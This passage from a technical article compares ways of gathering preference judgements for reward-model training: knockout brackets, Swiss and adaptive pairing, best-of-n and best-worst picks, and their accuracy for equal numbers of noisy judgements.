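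The team also adds inferred pairs, which nobody judged. In the bracket above, A beat C and C beat D, so the training data can include A over D. A's win over E in the final implies that A is also better than F, G and H, because E had beaten F and G, and G had beaten H.

Every round of a complete bracket adds the same number of known pairs. In round i there are n / 2^i matches. The loser of each one already ranks above 2^(i−1) − 1 other responses, so the winner now ranks above all of those and the loser too, which makes 2^(i−1) new pairs. Multiplying the two gives n/2 pairs per round. With log2 n rounds, the total is:

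known pairs = (n/2) × log2 n

A bracket of eight responses gives four known pairs in each of three rounds, for a total of 12. The judge decides seven of them and the other five are inferred, which leaves 16 of the 28 possible pairs unknown. The share of known pairs falls as brackets grow, to 80 out of 496 with 32 responses.

Inferred pairs require no extra judgments, but with them one mistake can make several pairs wrong. Suppose H is the best of the eight, but the judge wrongly chooses G over H in the first round. E later beats G, and A beats E. The data then include G over H, E over H, and A over H, all of which are false. That makes three of the 12 training pairs wrong, compared with one of seven without inferred pairs and one of 28 under full comparison.

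A mistake in the final can spread even further, since A over F, A over G and A over H all depend on A's win over E. If that verdict was wrong, A may still be better than F, G or H, but the bracket no longer gives a good reason to think so. Consistent biases can spread in the same way. The Gen-T Team found that one of its AI judges preferred longer responses regardless of their quality. A padded response could win three matches because of its length, and the data would rank it above all seven others.

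Despite this risk, inferred pairs helped in the team's own test. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.587 on a Russian translation of the benchmark RewardBench 2 when the team trained it with inferred pairs, and 0.533 when they trained it without them. The model improved in all five categories, but nearly half of the total gain came from "focus", where its score rose from 0.324 to 0.453.

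Adding inferred pairs also makes the training set larger, so the gain may have come partly from having more data. Training a third model on an equal number of directly judged pairs would test this. For a developer who has already paid for a bracket, the source of the gain matters less, because the inferred pairs require no more judging. But a developer still deciding what to buy might gain as much or more from five more judged comparisons per prompt.

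## The case for Swiss and other adaptive pairing

In a three-round Swiss tournament among eight responses, five of the 12 comparisons are between responses that have already lost a comparison, so a response can still rank highly after a single bad judgement.

An adaptive pairing rule uses the results so far to choose the next pair, and the Swiss system is one example. Other adaptive rules use more mathematics, but most also favor comparisons whose results are hard to predict.

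### Three rounds with eight responses

In Swiss chess tournaments, players with similar records meet in each round, and the international chess federation's *Basic Rules for Swiss Systems* (FIDE, 2025) forbid rematches.

A Swiss tournament could start with the same first round as the earlier knockout, where A beat B, C beat D, E beat F, and G beat H. In the second round, the four winners play each other and so do the four losers. Suppose A beats C, E beats G, B beats D, and H beats F.

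Before the third round, A and E have two wins each, B, C, G and H have one each, and D and F have none. A beats E, and D beats F. G and H have already met, so B plays G and C plays H. B and H win.

| Response | Wins | Opponents | Buchholz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | B, C, E | 5 |
| B | 2 | A, D, G | 5 |
| E | 2 | F, G, A | 4 |
| H | 2 | G, F, C | 2 |
| C | 1 | D, A, H | 6 |
| G | 1 | H, E, B | 6 |
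| D | 1 | C, B, F | 3 |
| F | 0 | E, H, D | 5 |

The Buchholz score breaks ties by favoring entrants that faced stronger opponents. FIDE's *Tie-Break Regulations* (2024) define it as the sum of the opponents' scores. B's opponents won three, one and one of their comparisons, which gives B a Buchholz score of 5. H's opponents won only two in total, so H ranks below B. C and G remain tied, and the organizer would need another tie-break or a draw of lots.

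B benefits most from the Swiss system here. It met the eventual winner in the first round, so a knockout would have eliminated it after one comparison, but in the Swiss it finished second. However, it finished ahead of E by only one Buchholz point, and only because D beat F in the last round, a comparison that involved neither B nor E. If F had won, E would have finished ahead of B.

A developer can instead fit a Bradley-Terry model to all 12 comparisons to account more carefully for the opponents' strength. But if there are no ties, one response always finishes this tournament with three wins and another with none. Their best-fitting scores are infinite unless the developer pulls extreme records toward the middle, as Hamilton and Tawn describe.

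Some chess rules need adapting for preference data. With an odd number of players, one sits out and usually gets the points for a win, but a developer shouldn't turn that win into a training pair. The ban on rematches also makes less sense when raters are noisy, because a second judgement of a close pair can be more useful than a first judgement of a lopsided one. FIDE's limit on how often a player can have the white pieces is easier to apply, since a developer could use a similar rule to balance which response raters see first.

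### Why close pairs are informative

Suppose A and B have a Bradley-Terry score difference of d, and A has a chance p of winning. Let y be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 if the rater chooses B. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a guess at d fits the result, is:

log-likelihood = y × d − ln(1 + e^d)

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, differentiate this twice. The slope is y − p, and the curvature is −p(1 − p), whichever response wins. A sharper curve means that the fit gets worse more quickly as the guess moves away from the best value, so the data narrow down d more tightly. This is where the p(1 − p) formula for the information in one comparison comes from. The information from several independent comparisons adds up. After m comparisons of the same pair, the typical error in the estimate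 of d is about:

standard error = 1 / √(m × p(1 − p))

The last column below shows roughly how many comparisons it takes to reach a standard error of 0.2.

| Favorite's chance of winning | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 104 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2,525 |

A pair with a 60% favorite is almost as informative as an even one, so the Swiss system only needs to match responses roughly. Most of its advantage comes from avoiding very lopsided pairs.

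Adaptive pairing helps more when the responses differ more in quality. If eight responses have scores spaced one point apart, comparing neighbors gives 2.4 times as much information as comparing pairs at random. If the scores are only 0.2 apart, it gives about 10% more. Adaptive pairing therefore helps little when one model has written eight responses of similar quality.

The formula also measures only the information a comparison gives about the difference between the two responses being compared. A developer who compared only neighboring responses would learn each small gap well but could badly misjudge the distance from first to last, because the errors add up along the chain. Since p isn't known in advance, a tournament also has to estimate it from early results, which may be wrong.

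### A simulation with 100 items

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, by Andreas Chouliaras and Dimitris Chatzopoulos, tests Swiss pairing with simulated raters. The researchers gave 100 items true values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. The raters usually preferred the item with the higher value but sometimes made mistakes or declared a tie. The researchers then measured the correlation between each method's estimates and the true values.

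The baseline fitted a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs. Other methods compared all 4,950 pairs, and scored the items either by wins or by Elo ratings. The two main Swiss methods also used Elo ratings, which start equal and change after each round:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

K controls how far one result can move a rating. The plain Swiss method pairs items with equal ratings and stops when no two items share a rating, after about 500 comparisons.

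Swiss InfoGain, the researchers' method, starts with random pairs. After each round, it uses the current ratings to calculate p(1 − p) for every possible pair, where p is the predicted probability that one item beats the other. It then works down the list from the most informative pair, discarding pairs with nearly certain results. It can therefore pair items with different records. It stops when no informative pairs remain.

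Comparing all 4,950 pairs gave a correlation of about 0.96. With around 550 comparisons, only the two Swiss methods beat the Bradley-Terry baseline, and Swiss InfoGain outperformed even the methods that used all the pairs.

A second experiment varied the budget from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, with 100 runs. Comparing all pairs and counting wins clearly overtook Swiss InfoGain only above 15,000 comparisons, or about three judgements per pair. The Bradley-Terry baseline needed more than 17,500 to overtake Swiss InfoGain. The researchers describe these results as savings of 83% and 86%.

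It is unclear how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain used. The reported figure is about 550, a ninth of all pairs, in the first experiment, but an average of "fewer than 2500", about half of all pairs, in the second. The claimed savings are based on the higher figure.

The formula for the raters' choices also contains an apparent mistake. Leaving ties aside, the printed version is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^((value of B − value of A) / 400))

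Elo's formula normally has 10 in place of e, and the win rates that the researchers quote mostly match base 10.

| Difference in value | Quoted win rate | With base e | With base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 56% | 64% |
| 200 | 72% | 62% | 76% |
| 400 | about 90% | 73% | 91% |

This may be only a misprint, and the figure for 200 points may be a separate error. But if the simulation used e, its raters were much noisier than the researchers describe. Two items drawn at random differ by 226 points on average, and with that gap the better one wins 79% of the time in base 10 but 64% in base e.

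The choice of pairs alone can't easily explain why Swiss InfoGain beat full comparison. With base 10 and no ties, an average pair in this pool provides about 0.17 units of information, and no pair can provide more than 0.25. A perfectly chosen comparison therefore provides at most about 1.5 times as much information as an average one. At that rate, 550 perfectly chosen comparisons are equivalent to about 800 average ones, and 2,500 are equivalent to about 3,700, both well short of full comparison's 4,950.

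Some of the advantage probably comes from how the methods turn results into scores. Counting wins, for example, pushes the scores of the best items closer together, and likewise those of the worst items, which lowers the correlation with the true values even when the order is right. The Bradley-Terry baseline may also be weaker than it should be, because it makes only 20 small corrections to its starting scores and may stop short of the best fit when data are scarce.

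The study is still useful evidence that matching items can beat random pairing on a small budget. But all its raters were simulated, and they made independent errors around a fixed set of true values, so they had no underlying circular preferences. The study also didn't train a reward model. The paper presents its method as a way to collect better training pairs, but ranking 100 known items well doesn't show that a model trained on those pairs would score new responses well.

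### Adaptive rules beyond the Swiss system

A weakness of p(1 − p) is that it ignores how much is already known. Two responses with equal estimated scores look like a good pair whether raters have judged them twice or 200 times. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, address this with an algorithm called ASAP, which keeps an estimate of each item's score and of the uncertainty around it. For each candidate pair, it calculates how much the estimates would change if A won and if B won, then takes a weighted average:

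expected information gain = P(A wins) × change if A wins + P(B wins) × change if B wins

The algorithm measures the change using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It favors pairs with a high expected gain, so it tends to pair items that are closely matched and poorly measured.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues compared ASAP with the Swiss system and other methods on 20 simulated items. ASAP estimated the items' scores more accurately than the Swiss system, whether the scores were close together or far apart. But methods based on information gain were not clearly better than Swiss and sorting methods at ranking the items. A developer who only needs a ranking may therefore gain little from the extra computation.

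When the items had similar scores, ASAP compared all pairs about equally often, much as full comparison does. This fits the earlier calculation that matching matters little when the responses are close.

ASAP was also the most accurate method in simulations that used win rates from human judgements of image and video quality. These simulations did not include the Swiss system, which the researchers had already dropped because of its larger score errors.

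Jayasinghe and colleagues found that the best rule for choosing pairs depends on rater noise. In simulations with 5 to 25 items, choosing the pair with the most uncertain result worked best at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise level, choosing pairs expected to spread the estimated scores apart relative to their uncertainty worked better. Their proof that the estimated ranking eventually becomes correct requires every pair to keep receiving a share of the comparisons, so their algorithm sometimes chooses a pair at random. They also cite a warning that adaptive pairing can inflate the usual measures of reliability.

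Another approach is to keep comparing two items until the winner is clear. Ren and colleagues use this in an algorithm for finding the best k items. It picks one item as a reference point and compares each of the others with it repeatedly. After t comparisons, it calculates a margin of error around the other item's share of wins:

margin = √(ln(π²t² / 3δ) / 2t)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of a mistake. The algorithm stops comparing two items once the share of wins differs from 50% by more than the margin. The t² widens the margin because the algorithm checks after every comparison, and each check is another chance for a lucky streak to cause a mistake. If the algorithm reaches a preset limit first, it sorts items by their share of wins and puts those near 50% in a middle group. If the cutoff for the best k falls among the items clearly above or clearly below the reference item, the algorithm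 repeats the process on that group. If the cutoff falls in the middle group, the algorithm fills the remaining places with any items from that group and stops.

This method automatically uses fewer comparisons on easy pairs. With δ = 0.1, a pair needs 19 comparisons if one item wins them all, about 170 if it steadily wins 70%, and about 850 if it wins 60%. That is far too many for human raters judging eight responses to every prompt, although a developer could loosen the stopping rule. Adaptive methods can still save many comparisons on large sets. Ren and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which active ranking of a crowdsourced dataset used 3% of the comparisons and performed almost as well as ranking from the full data.

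### Adaptive scheduling with human experts

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) used adaptive pairing to schedule comparisons by human raters. It tested ten AI tools that build websites and apps from written descriptions. Each tool was given the same 30 tasks, though one needed shortened prompts. A panel of 194 designers, developers and other professionals cast 4,075 votes on which of two results they would rather deliver to a client.

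The software scored each possible pair on four things:

- whether the tools had appeared about as often as the others
- whether they had rarely met before
- how uncertain their ratings were
- how closely matched they were

It combined these into a weighted score and subtracted penalties, for example when an expert had already seen the pair. The experts then judged the highest-scoring pair. The ratings came from TrueSkill, a system for matching video game players that tracks each player's estimated skill and the uncertainty of that estimate.

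The schedule shows that a working system can't choose pairs only for the information they provide. A rule that always chose the closest pair could repeatedly show the same two websites, which would bore the experts and leave other tools with few votes.

But Jung and colleagues did not test their schedule against random pairing, so their results don't show whether it improved the ranking. They also needed it less than the number of tools suggests. Ten tools make 45 pairs per task, or 1,350 across 30 tasks, so 4,075 votes would have been enough to judge every pair three times.

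### The cost of waiting

The main practical objection to adaptive pairing is the wait between rounds, which can be a problem even with an AI judge. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write 20 solutions to a programming problem, compare them and improve the better ones. It compares random pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model, so all the comparisons in each stage can run at once. The whole process takes eight steps of about 200 seconds each, or 27 minutes.

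Their design compares each solution with four others in each of three stages, then with ten others in a final stage. A Swiss tournament with the same number of comparisons would need four rounds in each of the first three stages and ten in the last. The process would then take 26 steps instead of eight, and nearly an hour and a half instead of 27 minutes.

One solution is to choose pairs in batches. *Hybrid-MST* (2018) does this for crowdsourcing, where many raters work at the same time. For n items, it chooses n − 1 comparisons that connect all the items, directly or through other items, favoring comparisons with high expected information gain. For eight responses, a batch has seven comparisons, the same number as a whole knockout, but raters can judge all seven at once.

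Batching can also improve accuracy. Mikhailiuk and colleagues found that ASAP, which uses the same approach, gave better results when it chose pairs in batches than when it chose them one at a time. The one-at-a-time version compared some items far more often than others, while each batch includes every item at least once.

Another option is to start with random pairs, which the developer can prepare in advance, and switch to Swiss pairing later. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* tests several versions and finds that an even split between random and Swiss rounds works best on average. But with about 550 comparisons, this hybrid did worse than fitting a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs alone. It reduced the waiting but lost the accuracy that made Swiss pairing attractive. Replacing the hybrid's Elo ratings with a Bradley-Terry model might recover some of that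 accuracy.

Waiting is less of a problem when a developer has many prompts. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each, every Swiss round contains 40,000 comparisons. Raters can work on other prompts while the software uses one prompt's results to pair its responses for the next round. This doesn't help if a vendor delivers results only in weekly batches.

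## The case for picking the best of several at once

In a best-of-n pick, a rater chooses one of n responses without waiting for earlier results. Ziegler and colleagues used this format in 2019 to train an early reward model for text. Their hired raters chose the best of four continuations of a story, looking for a positive mood in one task and vivid description in another. With about 5,000 picks per task for training, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for mood and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 picks gave about the same results.

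Some later projects, such as InstructGPT, collected rankings instead. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes using rankings partly to decide whom to hire. But picks are still used on a large scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes a dataset of more than 233,000 human choices from five countries, in which each rater chose among four responses.

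Raters can express their preferences more fully when choosing from a larger set, provided the responses differ. When the researchers generated four responses to everyday prompts in the usual way, an AI judge found one reflecting traditional values in only 15% of sets. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Most of this benefit comes from varying the responses, though, since raters could also have compared them in pairs.

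### The softmax formula

The usual model of a pick extends the Bradley-Terry model. With four responses, the formula is:

P(A is picked) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))

This is the softmax formula. If A and B are the only responses, dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model with the four-response version of the softmax formula.

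Suppose A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. A rater picks A 64% of the time, B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends this to full rankings by treating each ranking as a series of picks: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The chance of the order A, B, C, D is 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73, or 31%.

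### What one task yields

Choosing the best of four items settles three of the six pairs. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains why it helps to ask for the worst as well. If A is best and D is worst, the rater has settled every pair except B and C.

| Task with four responses | Pairs settled | Possible orders left | Worth in separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 pick | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
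| Best-worst choice | 5 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Full ranking | 6 | 1 | 3.8 |

The last column shows how many independent comparisons, spread evenly over the six pairs, would estimate the scores equally well. It assumes that the four responses are evenly matched and that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model. For a pick from n responses, the calculation is short. After m picks, the typical squared error in the gap between two scores is 2n/m. After M separate comparisons, it is 4(n − 1)/M. These are equal when:

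M = 2m × (n − 1) / n

One pick from four is therefore worth 1.5 comparisons, one pick from eight is worth 1.75, and no pick is worth more than two, however many responses the rater reads. Counting a pick from eight as seven comparisons greatly overstates what the developer has learned.

In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) prove that, in the hardest cases, the number of picks needed to find a nearly best item grows at the same rate whether the rater sees two items at a time or many. With more items shown, each pick tests more of them, but each item also has more competition for first place. If the rater ranks the top m items instead, the minimum number of responses needed falls by a factor of m.

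Larger sets can help more when one response stands out. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives a bound on the number of picks that depends on the average strength of the k strongest items, where k is the set size. When one item is far stronger than the rest, this average falls as k grows, and the number of picks needed can fall with it.

The main weakness of a pick is that it doesn't show how good the losers were. If a rater picks A, B may have been a close second or nonsense. Training with the softmax formula fills in the missing information from the current scores. In the example above, when A wins, B gets 67% of the total downward push on the losers' scores, C 24% and D 9%. B gets the most because it was the most likely of the three to win, even if the rater thought it was the worst.

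Researchers often turn picks into pairs. For example, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 English-language picks from Zhang, Milli and colleagues' dataset into 9,432 pairs. Like pairs taken from a ranking, these are not independent judgements.

### Evidence for best-worst choices

The best-known test of best-worst choices compares them with ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowd workers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one arm, 20 workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, workers saw four terms at a time and chose the most positive and the most negative. Each term appeared in eight different groups of four, and ten workers judged each group. Each arm had about 64,000 tasks.

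The researchers scored the best-worst choices by simple counting:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split each method's judgements in half, scored the terms from each half, and correlated the two rankings. Over 100 repetitions, the correlation averaged 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst choices reached 0.95 with only 30% as many tasks.

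The advantage was larger for more complicated phrases. For phrases containing a negation, the correlation was 0.91 with best-worst choices and 0.78 with ratings. For the 83 of these phrases that were positive, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 with best-worst choices and 0.17 with ratings. Workers who rated the same term twice also gave a different answer 37% of the time.

But the 30% figure counts reading four terms and making two choices as one task. To reach 0.95, each half of the ratings data needed ten ratings per term. The best-worst data needed three groups of four for every term, which is 12 readings per term. So best-worst workers read slightly more terms but made only six choices per term instead of ten. Kiritchenko and Mohammad acknowledge that the two tasks take different kinds of mental effort, but they did not measure the difference.

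Their study also did not test pairwise comparison, so it supports preferring best-worst choices over ratings, but not over pairwise comparison. The WASSA-2017 organizers later extended best-worst choices to whole tweets, though a tweet is still much easier to keep in mind than a long chatbot answer. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) applies the method to automatic annotation of emotion.

### How much reading a pick saves

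Reading the prompt only once saves the most when the prompt is long and the responses are short. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization tasks, an article could be up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long and a summary up to 75. The table below covers a task at those limits and a more typical chatbot exchange with a 50-word prompt and 500-word answers. It assumes a different rater does each comparison.

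| Design for four responses | Summaries, tokens to read | Chatbot answers, words to read |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 pick | 800 | 2,050 |
| Knockout, three comparisons | 1,950 | 3,150 |
| Full comparison, six comparisons | 3,900 | 6,300 |

A pick requires the least reading in both cases but provides less information. For evenly matched responses, it provides as much information as 1.5 separate comparisons, which would take 975 tokens of reading for the summaries and 1,575 words for the chatbot answers. Relative to the reading required, a pick therefore provides more information than separate comparisons for summaries but less for chatbot answers.

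A rater who has read four responses to pick the best can also pick the worst without reading anything more. Together, the two choices are equivalent to about 3.6 pairwise comparisons. Making those comparisons separately would require reading about 3,800 words instead of 2,050. If raters can make both choices as carefully as they compare two responses, a developer who shows them four should usually ask for the worst as well as the best.

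### Tired raters and long answers

That condition may not hold, because raters may forget or skim parts of four long answers. None of the studies above measured how accuracy changes with answer length or hours worked, so it is hard to say how many responses are too many.

Ziegler and colleagues report that the choices were difficult. One summary might be accurate but repetitive, while another is fluent but misses the main point, so the rater has to decide which fault matters more. Even the researchers found it hard to do this consistently. They suggest asking raters to describe a summary's problems instead, since two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both faults are real.

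Some raters may also have relied on a shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues' most heavily trained summarizer learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% of the time on one dataset and 84% on the other. The researchers suspect that raters looked mainly for copying, which is a quick way to check accuracy. Showing four summaries at once may have encouraged this, but the researchers did not try the same task with two.

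Low agreement between raters is weaker evidence against picks than it looks, because agreement naturally falls as the number of options rises. This applies whether the 38% and 46% rates mentioned earlier measure agreement between two hired raters, as Ziegler and colleagues say in their appendix, or between researchers and raters, as they say in their main text. Suppose raters choose among four responses, picking one 56% of the time and each of the other three about 15% of the time. Two raters then agree 38% of the time. Under the softmax formula, the same raters would choose the favorite over any one of the others 79% of the time, and would agree about that pair 67% of the time.

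Balancing the order of responses is also harder with four, because two responses have only two possible orders and four have 24. A simpler solution is to use four orders that put each response in each position once, although this does not balance which responses appear next to each other.

### When the other options change the choice

In the softmax formula, the odds of picking A over B do not depend on the other options. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a rater is 2.7 times as likely to pick A as B, whether or not C and D are also available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people's choices often violate it.

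Research on shopping has found two well-known cases where people's choice between two options depends on what else is in the set. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of one option makes that option more popular. For example, a thorough answer might gain votes because the set includes another answer that is just as long but less thorough. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular because a new option places it between two extremes. *DeepHalo* (2026) models both effects by letting an option's score depend on the others in the set, which a reward model that scores each response separately cannot do.

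Near-copies cause a more serious problem. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) consider training sets with one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three answers from GPT-4 that are more informative. They report that the reward model can learn to score the GPT-3.5 style higher even when a large majority of raters prefer GPT-4's.

This happens because the three similar answers split the vote. Suppose 60% of raters want an informative answer and 40% want a short one. The short answer gets 40% of the picks, and each informative answer gets 20%. Fitting the softmax formula to these picks gives the short answer a higher score, which implies that it would beat an informative one 67% of the time, when it would actually win only 40% of direct comparisons. With three near-copies, an informative answer gets the higher score only if more than 75% of raters want one.

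Turning the picks into pairs does not help, because the short answer still beats each informative answer twice as often as it loses to it. Comparing two responses at a time avoids the problem, as does removing near-copies before raters see the set. The problem is another reason to vary the responses deliberately.

The other options in a list may affect AI judges too. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made 299,463 calls to an AI model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. The task was to label short texts, such as questions to a bank. Adding a paraphrase of the strongest wrong label lowered the right label's average probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, while the softmax formula predicted about 49%. Most of the probability given to the paraphrase came from the wrong label it resembled. The odds of the right label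 against the original wrong one rose by a factor of about 1.8 when the paraphrase came first in the list and 1.4 when it came last.

Seeing the options together also made the model more accurate. When the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the other options no longer affected the model's judgment, but it chose the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. Labels are much simpler than chatbot answers, so the size of these effects may be different for chatbot answers.

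### Narrowing down a large pool

No rater can usefully pick the best of forty long answers, so a developer with a large pool has to narrow it down first. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combine two simple kinds of judgement under a single budget: thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of one item, and comparisons of two. Their model gives every item a hidden quality, θ:

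P(A gets a thumbs-up) = Φ(β₀ × (θ_A − θ₀))

P(A beats B) = Φ(β₁ × (θ_A − θ_B))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve, θ₀ is the quality at which a thumbs-up is as likely as a thumbs-down, and the two βs describe how precise each kind of judgement is.

The method tracks each item's estimated quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. To find the best k items, it first sets a cutoff so that the expected number of items above it is k. It then estimates the total amount by which the items it would select might fall below the cutoff and the others might rise above it. It next requests the judgement that should reduce this total most for its cost. Near the end of the budget, the method switches to judgements that could immediately improve the selection.

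Goldberger and Rudi tested this only on simulated raters, who were right 75% of the time when rating a random item and 85% when comparing a random pair. The pools had 10 to 160 items, and the budget in units was four times the number of items. Each rating used 1 unit and each comparison used 2 or 3. They measured error as the total quality lost by not selecting the true best items.

The flexible method mostly used ratings at first to find the promising items, then comparisons to separate them. Ratings alone lost 1.34 to 15.9 times as much quality as the flexible method. Comparisons alone did about as well as the flexible method when each comparison used 2 units of the budget. When each used 3 units, the loss rose by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the flexible method. A fixed plan that used half the budget on ratings and then the other half on comparisons did worse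 than the flexible method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%.

The case for mixing therefore depends on comparisons costing clearly more than twice as much as ratings. Reading alone doesn't account for that difference, because a rater comparing two responses reads the prompt only once, which makes less than twice as much reading as a rating. Ratings would need another advantage, such as much faster decisions.

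The model also assumes that ratings and comparisons measure the same quality, which may be wrong for chatbot answers. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group of people rate the responses in 500 pairs and another group compare them directly. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons 58% of the time. Ties inflate this figure, since both methods allowed them and random answers would disagree 67% of the time if all three outcomes were equally likely. But people also seemed to value different things in each task, giving higher ratings to denser answers while favoring accuracy in comparisons. If that is typical, early ratings could remove the accurate answers that people would have chosen in a direct comparison.

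## Which design is most accurate for the same number of noisy judgements?

Suppose one of four responses is better than the other three, which are equally good. The best response beats each rival with probability p, and comparisons between rivals are coin tosses. A knockout takes three judgements and a full pairwise comparison takes six, but both pick the best response with probability p². If p is 0.7, both succeed 49% of the time.

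The knockout's accuracy is simple to calculate because the best response has to win a semi-final and a final. Under full comparison, with ties for first place broken at random, the best response's chance of being chosen depends on how many of its three comparisons it wins.

| Wins for the best response | Chance of this | Chance at p = 0.7 | Chance of then finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 34.3% | 1 |
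| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 44.1% | 1/3 |
| 0 or 1 | the rest | 21.6% | 0 |

The one-third depends on what happens among the rivals. Suppose the best response lost only to B, which still has to face C and D. A quarter of the time, B wins both and finishes first with three wins. Another quarter of the time, three responses tie on two wins each. In the remaining half, the best response ties with one rival. Its chance of finishing first is therefore:

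1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/3

Adding the rows of the table gives the total:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) × 1/3 = p²

Half of the judgements in a full pairwise comparison compare two responses other than the best one. These judgements can only reduce the best response's chance of ranking first, because each one adds a win to another response.

Repeating the knockout's matches is a better use of extra comparisons here. If each match goes to the first response with two wins, the best response wins a match 78.4% of the time and the bracket 61% of the time. A match needs a third comparison only when the first two disagree, so the first round takes 4.92 comparisons on average and the final 2.44, for a total of about 7.4. Repeating only the final raises the best response's chance of winning the bracket to 55% and takes 4.4 comparisons on average, fewer than the six in a full comparison.

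Glenn's *A comparison of the effectiveness of tournaments* (1960) also studied four players. According to *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024), the best-of-three knockout was the most likely of Glenn's five formats to find the best player, and the ordinary knockout was the least likely.

Full comparison is better at ordering the other responses. Even with a perfect rater, a four-response knockout leaves three possible orders, while a full comparison leaves one. If the better response wins any comparison 70% of the time, ranking the four by wins after a full comparison puts 69% of pairs in the right order, counting a tie as half right. A knockout with a random draw, which leaves the two semi-final losers tied, gets 64% right. The full comparison uses twice as many comparisons for this modest gain.

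### Simulated tournaments with 32 players

The largest equal-budget test comes from sport. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2022), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated tournaments among 32 players with a known true order. They used six sets of winning probabilities and ran each one a million times. Three sets came from real ratings in chess, soccer and tennis. The other three used a simple formula:

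P(A beats B) = 0.5 + skill × (rank of B − rank of A) / 100

Rank 1 is the best player, and the formula limits win probabilities to between 0 and 1. With a skill setting of 1, the best player beats the second-best 51% of the time and the worst 81% of the time. With a setting of 10, the best player beats the second-best 60% of the time and never loses to anyone ranked sixth or lower.

The simulated knockout among 32 players took 80 matches, the same number as a five-round Swiss. An ordinary knockout of that size takes 31, but in this one the losers kept playing for the lower places. The researchers counted ranking errors, meaning pairs in which the weaker player finished above the stronger one.

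| Winning probabilities | Runs in which the Swiss made fewer ranking errors |
|---|---|
| Chess ratings | 56% |
| Skill setting 1 | 64% |
| Soccer ratings | 67% |
| Tennis ratings | 71% |
| Skill setting 5 | 90% |
| Skill setting 10 | 94% |

The Swiss system was better under all six sets of probabilities, though only slightly for the chess players. Swiss pairing also did better in Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulation with 100 items when there were few judgements. Its advantage will probably be closer to the small one for chess players when all the responses come from one model, because such responses are often similar in quality.

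A knockout makes some ranking errors even without rater noise. If the two best of 32 players meet in the first round, the loser can finish no higher than 17th, because all 16 first-round winners place higher. In a Swiss tournament, the same player can win the next four matches and finish near the top.

Sziklai and colleagues found that having every pairing in a knockout play three matches, for a total of 240, reduced ranking errors by less than 8% under every set of win probabilities. Two linked knockouts with different draws did better with only 160 matches, because they gave players new opponents. Repetition also barely changes the result of a very close match. A player with a 51% chance of winning a single match has only a 51.5% chance of winning a best-of-three.

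Repeating matches helped more when everyone had already played everyone else. Repeating the full comparison, which raised the total from 496 matches to 992, reduced ranking errors by about 15% with the chess ratings and 40% with the largest skill gaps. So extra comparisons of the same pairs reduce noise, but they can't correct a bracket that placed players unfairly.

Seeding helped less than its popularity in sport suggests. It improved the results by up to 10% when the organizers knew the true order, but by at most 3% when the researchers made the seeds more realistic, using 900 records of how far chess players' results had differed from their ratings. A reward model's scores for eight similar responses could be even less reliable than chess ratings, although the researchers didn't test this.

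### Finding the winner is a different test

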